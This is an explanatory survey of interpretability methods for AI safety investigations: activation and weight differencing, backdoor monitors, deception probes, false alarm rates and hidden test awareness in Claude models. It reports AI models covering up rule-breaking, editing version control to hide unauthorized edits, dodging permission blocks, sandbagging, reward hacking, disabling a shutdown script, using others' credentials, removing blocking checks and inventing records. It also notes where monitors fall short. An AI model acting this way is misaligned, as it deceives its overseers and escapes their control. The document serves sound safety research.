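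Direct logit attribution shows how a neuron's minor side effect can dominate the prediction when its activation is very large. Suppose a neuron's activation normally peaks at 1, where it adds 0.05 to the logit for "captain". This multiplies the odds of "captain" by about 1.05, which is too little to notice. At an activation of 100, the neuron adds 5 to the logit and multiplies the odds by about 148. If the model then writes "I am the captain", the rest of the reply will probably stay in character, because the model predicts each new word from the text so far, including its own.

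The library is still a good source of hypotheses, because it covers every neuron and shows which ones can change the answer. To test whether a "captain" neuron is related to captains in ordinary use, a researcher can read the texts that activate it and repeat the push at its highest natural activation. The evidence for a connection is much stronger if the persona appears at that value than if it appears only at ten times that value. The researcher can then ask the model to play a captain, check whether the neuron becomes active, and replace its activation with the average. If this weakens the character more than doing the same to other neurons, the neuron probably helps produce it. If nothing changes, another part of the model may be able to take over the neuron's role, or the persona may exist only under the push.

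The whole survey also needs a baseline. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how often any large disturbance produces a persona. If that rate is close to 3.9%, the count is better evidence of how easily the model loses its identity than of what its neurons do. The question matters too, since "Who are you?" invites a character more than a request for a recipe does. The library also applies its method to other models, including talkie, which normally answers as a person of its time. For talkie, an ordinary human identity counts as normal, so the number of personas depends on who the model claims to be before its neurons are changed.

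## Using weights and activations in a safety investigation

Nobody can study every neuron in a large model, so investigators must decide where to look. An earlier version of the same model is one of the best guides. Investigators usually want to know what the latest round of training changed, and if they have the weights from before and after it, they can subtract one set from the other. Without an earlier version, they can search for a particular behaviour, such as lying, or start from an incident in which the model did something worrying.

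### Comparing a model before and after training

#### Differences in activations

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether someone who has never seen those examples can work out what they were about. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracted the activations:

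δ = h_after − h_before

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, then averaged δ, the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, over the texts. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference meant that fine-tuning had changed the model's activations even on other subjects.

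The team interpreted the average difference with the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model produces next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Another model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

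The researchers studied 33 test models, built from seven language models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, which also made them misbehave more generally. Another six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to describe each model's fine-tuning, and a second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject.

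| Evidence given to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the activation differences identified the subject more than twice as often, with a tenth of the prompts. The secret-word models were an exception because they openly revealed the game in conversation, so an agent could discover it without inspecting their internals.

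An auditor may not have the version of the model from just before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ten of the false-fact models, using the original base model instead. The difference then also included all the training that had turned the base model into a chat model. The agent's grades were about the same.

This robustness raised a concern about the test models. Each false-fact model was fine-tuned on documents about a single topic, so it could improve its predictions by always representing that topic. To check this explanation, the team replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's value. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried, but better on ordinary web text in two of them, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting.

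Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts reduced the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The mixture also weakened the false beliefs in one small Llama model, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

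The 91% success rate applies to models whose training was unusually easy to detect. The method may find nothing in a model fine-tuned on varied data, and someone hiding a harmful behaviour could deliberately add unrelated text to the training data. The same doubt applies to activation oracles, which researchers also tested on secret-word models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building test models, as long as the model still learns the intended behaviour.

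#### Differences in weights

Activation differences depend on the texts that the researcher chooses, and those texts may all fail to trigger a backdoor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) instead subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply singular value decomposition to the difference. This gives the directions in the residual stream along which fine-tuning most changed the layers' outputs. In every layer, they keep the 20 strongest directions from the attention output matrix and 20 from the neurons' output matrix, for a total of 1,280 in a model with 32 layers.

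They then monitor these directions while people use the model. For each direction, the software records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation in ordinary traffic, and flags any input that falls outside that range. The method needs no examples of bad behaviour, and its false alarm rate has a predictable upper limit. If all the traffic so far is ordinary, the latest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, that limit falls below 1% after about 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because many directions reach their extremes on the same texts.

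Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered replies the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In one of these models, they also tried to separate triggered from untriggered prompts using the main directions of variation in the activations. This worked with 313 triggered prompts but failed with ten. A direction from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly.

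After flagging an input, the monitor widens its range to include that input, so the same trigger may pass the second time unless the operator prevents the update. The monitor also can't identify the trigger before someone uses it.

The method was less consistent on three models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. It recognised between 36% and 95% of questions about the removed topics. But steering along the same directions partly restored dangerous knowledge in one model. The training had only made that knowledge harder to reach, although a test of behaviour alone would have suggested it was gone.

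Backdoored test models raise the same doubt as the false-fact models, since the backdoor may account for much of what the fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan's audits of ordinary chat models are therefore valuable. In versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, the strongest directions pointed to mathematical problem solving, Chinese ideological content, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers found relevant examples in OLMo's fine-tuning data, which its developers have published. But this content made up large parts of the training. A backdoor that takes up a tiny part of a varied training set might change the weights too little to appear among the top 20 directions.

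The comparison also requires the original model. When the researchers applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Detecting deception with probes

Investigators who already know what they are looking for can train a linear probe on examples of it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 attempt by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested them in situations that the training data didn't cover, such as when the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging).

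An ordinary logistic probe was better at telling deceptive replies from text unrelated to deception than the difference between averages or probes built on sparse autoencoder features. The choice of method mattered less for telling deceptive replies from honest ones. Investigators need the comparison with unrelated text to estimate how often the probe would raise false alarms in ordinary use. They also need the comparison with honest replies in the same situation to check whether the probe responds to deception or only to the subject. For example, a probe could score well on insider trading by detecting talk of shares and secrets.

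#### Carrying a probe to a new setting

Real strategic deception is hard to collect, so researchers usually train deception probes on role-play or on instructions to lie. The probes then have to work on behaviour that differs from their training examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) measured how well they do this in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using probes trained on one of Apollo's role-play datasets. To improve the probes, the researchers had a language model describe the top examples for each direction, and restricted the probes to directions that looked relevant from those descriptions. A greedy search gave an upper bound on what choosing directions could achieve. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

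| New setting | Original probe | Selected directions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |
| Report on an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |

The original probe was only slightly better than guessing on sandbagging. The upper bound shows that the activations contained a much better signal that a linear probe could use. But an investigator facing a new kind of deception has no labelled examples for finding the best directions, and choosing them by description recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement on sandbagging. These results come from one layer of one model.

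Probes may transfer poorly partly because models have many signals related to deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models to argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions, and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until they found no more useful directions. This yielded about 20 directions in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. These needn't be separate mechanisms, since several directions can carry overlapping information. Still, a single probe's failure to detect deception is weak evidence of honesty when dozens of other directions carry a related signal.

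In the same study, the probes' accuracy also depended on the model. Probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70–80% on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. A probe that fails on a small model might therefore work on a larger one, but the researcher has to test this each time.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in detecting lies. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), their features failed to detect lying in a game where models had a reason to lie. The researchers found clearer patterns in 149 prompts about insider trading, but they sorted those replies by whether the model made a trade, found one without making it, or refused. A feature that separates these groups may represent refusal, so it would not necessarily help detect a lie.

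#### Whose activations the probe reads

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on tool-using agents under pressure to succeed. The researchers ran records of Gemini's behaviour through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to GLM's activations. The probe for falsification, such as inventing a result, had an AUROC of 0.979.

Investigators can use this setup even on a closed model whose activations they can't see. But the probe measures activations in GLM, not Gemini, and those can only reflect what GLM can infer from the record. The method is therefore closer to automated reading of the record than to an examination of Gemini itself. If Gemini concealed its intentions without leaving any sign in the text, GLM's activations couldn't reveal them.

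The AUROC also makes the probe look more useful than it is, because it averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms for practical use. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. When the false alarm rate was 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

The false alarm rate applies to each turn, while the catch rate applies to a whole record, so the two can't be compared directly. If an agent takes 20 turns and the errors are independent, a 2% false alarm rate per turn gives an honest record a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^20). Errors within one record probably tend to occur together, so the real figure may be lower, but an investigator should ask for the false alarm rate per record before relying on such a monitor.

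### The cost of false alarms

Even a much better probe produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of the deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones. A million replies would give these results:

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
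| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct. An alarm still raises the chance that a reply is deceptive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, but a single alarm is not enough to conclude that the model lied.

It would also be hard to tell the model in the table from a completely honest one by counting alarms. A completely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million replies, give or take 100 by chance, and the model in the table sets off only 94 more than that.

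For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to run the probe on about 31,500 honest replies without a false alarm. Many published tests use a few hundred examples, too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,500 from 1 in 500.

A second check greatly increases the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a slower method, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation, confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% are correct. The slower method has to examine only about 1% of the replies. This arrangement suits probes because they take so little computation to run. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites work by McKenzie and colleagues on probes that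 detect high-stakes conversations. Their best probes performed about as well as fine-tuned language models that used up to a million times as much computation.

The benefit depends on the two methods making different mistakes. If a novel about a fraudster sets off the probe and also confuses the second reader, the second check won't remove the false alarm.

Probes may be easier to use on behaviour that is more common than deliberate deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. If 5% of training attempts involved cheating, a probe with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 83% of its alarms. However, a probe can't establish the title's claim that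 models know they are cheating, because the signal could represent an unusual shortcut in the code without representing that the shortcut is wrong. Changing the signal and observing what the model does would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Investigators sometimes begin with a result that looks too good, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate of 0%. When Anthropic subtracted the direction for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This is evidence, unavailable from the behavioural record, that some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. The model still behaved well in the other 92% of cases. Nanda points out that this kind of experiment became possible only recently, because earlier models couldn't recognise tests reliably.

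The 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users, because the tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour and users never interact with a model that has a vector subtracted from its activations. The rise alone also doesn't prove that the subtraction worked by removing recognition. If removing recognition caused the rise, subtracting random vectors of the same length should have less effect, and subtracting directions computed from several differently worded pairs of prompts should have the same effect.

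OpenAI and Apollo Research ran a related experiment without using activations. They edited the written reasoning of models that often stated that they were being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these statements and less common when they added them. This result agrees with the Sonnet result and is easier to check, since anyone can read the edited text, but the method works only if the model writes down its suspicion.

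Claude Opus 4.6 often didn't say so when it seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Before releasing the model, Anthropic audited it partly with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and could have used this for blackmail. It refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". The Decoder reports that test recognition measured in this way exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the rate at which the model said it recognized a test stayed near zero in most of them.

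The internals suggest that the refusal is weaker evidence that the model wouldn't blackmail anyone than it seemed from the text alone. A model that suspects a scenario is artificial might refuse for that reason. The descriptions show that this known source of bias was probably present, but not that it caused the refusal. Measuring its effect would require an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

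Because these descriptions often contain invented details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. When they tested a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents given the descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. Outside auditors will rarely have that data, so this test is more realistic than one in which the agent can search it for the incriminating document. The misaligned model was still artificial, so the doubt about test models applies here too.

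### The Claude Mythos Preview investigation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's safety report, the *System Card* (2026), includes a long section of white-box analyses, which use the model's internals to study overly aggressive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and awareness of being tested or graded. Anthropic also monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts.

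The investigators used several of the methods researchers apply to smaller models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the analyses, describes how they trained a sparse autoencoder at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features mattered for an action. Features had labels such as "security bypass", "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

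#### Covering up

In a few cases during internal use, early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it, according to kenhuangus, a newsletter on AI agents that describes three. One version found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method and tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. Another found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-control system to keep the edits out of its history. A third tried to get around a permissions block by obscuring what it was requesting. Such cases made up less than 0.001% of interactions.

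The actions were visible without access to the model's internals, but activations helped explain why they happened. A model might remove an entry from a file's history because it misunderstood the task, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script because its instructions conflicted. But in Mythos Preview, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

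This evidence depends on how accurate the feature labels are. A feature labeled "concealment" could also activate when the model is processing a rule against concealment or evaluating how its action will look to others. The most important comparison is with similar tasks in which the model edited files openly. If the feature is just as active in those tasks, it adds little to the explanation.

This investigation sensibly confirmed an incident before using activations to explain it. If cover-ups occur in 1 in 100,000 interactions, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 1% false alarm rate, only about 1 in 1,050 of its alarms would be correct. Investigators who start with a confirmed incident avoid these false alarms because they already know that something happened and only need to distinguish between explanations.

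#### Unspoken test awareness

The white-box analysis also estimated that the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, according to the passage quoted in jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*. Reading the transcripts alone could not have produced this estimate, because the suspicions did not appear in the text.

A rate of 29% means that nearly a third of the main behavioural evidence may be biased, though not necessarily wrong, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would have anyway. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations of test awareness to see whether the behaviour changed. This second experiment bears directly on safety because it shows how much difference the suspicion makes, while measuring the suspicion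 shows only where a bias could exist.

Investigators also need to know how often the same method finds suspicion in conversations with real users. If the rate there were 1%, the 29% would be persuasive. If it were 25%, the method would mostly be detecting something else, such as general caution.

#### What the internals contributed to the verdict

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure it had, but that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Most of the evidence for these conclusions was behavioural, including automated audits, pilot users' reports and tests by outsiders. Anthropic used the model's internals mainly to explain individual incidents and to judge how far it could trust the behavioural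 tests.

Anthropic restricted the model's release because of its hacking skills, which the company could measure by giving it software to attack. Interpretability findings didn't determine that decision, but interpretability researchers did take part in an earlier one. Before allowing widespread internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, in which a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. A method that takes weeks can't contribute to a decision made in a day, so a review this short favours probes and existing autoencoders over a detailed study of a circuit.

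### Where the laboratories stand

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced the Google DeepMind team's move to pragmatic interpretability, which starts from safety problems. Nanda's summary of the team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a useful rule for investigators. Sparse autoencoders worked well when the team had no idea what was happening and wanted new hypotheses, but probes and steering vectors worked better when the team already knew which concept to detect or change.

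Nanda also describes a situation that a safety team should prepare for, in which a company catches its model inserting a serious security flaw into monitoring software. The model may just have been confused, and the company is unlikely to respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case about what happened and why. He thinks interpretability researchers can make progress on this problem, whether or not they use the model's internals.

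Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. One reason Lindsey gives is the growing number of real incidents, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions and cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems. His team has helped investigate several of these, including one in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Another reason he gives is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

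Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the false alarm calculation and the invented details in the descriptions. A monitor can help choose which conversations to examine even if its individual reports are often wrong, but the company needs other safeguards for the cases the monitor misses.

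Internals have a much smaller role in OpenAI's public account of its methods. OpenAI describes three approaches, all of which measure behaviour: fixed tests, observation of real use, and agents that search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. These findings are serious and required no access to activations, and a laboratory that invested only in interpretability would probably have missed them.

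On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

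### A checklist for safety claims based on internals

A reader who meets a claim such as "the model's activations show no sign of deception" can ask:

- Which model did the researchers examine? An early snapshot, a compressed copy or a second model reading the transcript may differ from the model that people use.
- Could someone have reached the same conclusion by reading the text? The researchers should report how well a text-only method does on the same cases.
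- Did the method work on a problem that arose naturally, or only on test models with narrow fine-tuning?
- Did the researchers test it in situations that differ from its training examples, including honest behaviour on the same subject?
- How many alarms would be right at the rate expected in real use? The answer requires a catch rate, a false alarm rate for the same unit (a turn, a reply or a conversation), and an estimate of how common the behaviour is.
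- If the claim concerns a cause, did changing the activations change the behaviour, and did random changes of the same size have less effect?
- If the claim is that something is absent, how often did the method find it in models where the researchers knew it was present and had tried to hide it?
- Does a second method with different weaknesses agree, and can anyone outside the company repeat the work?
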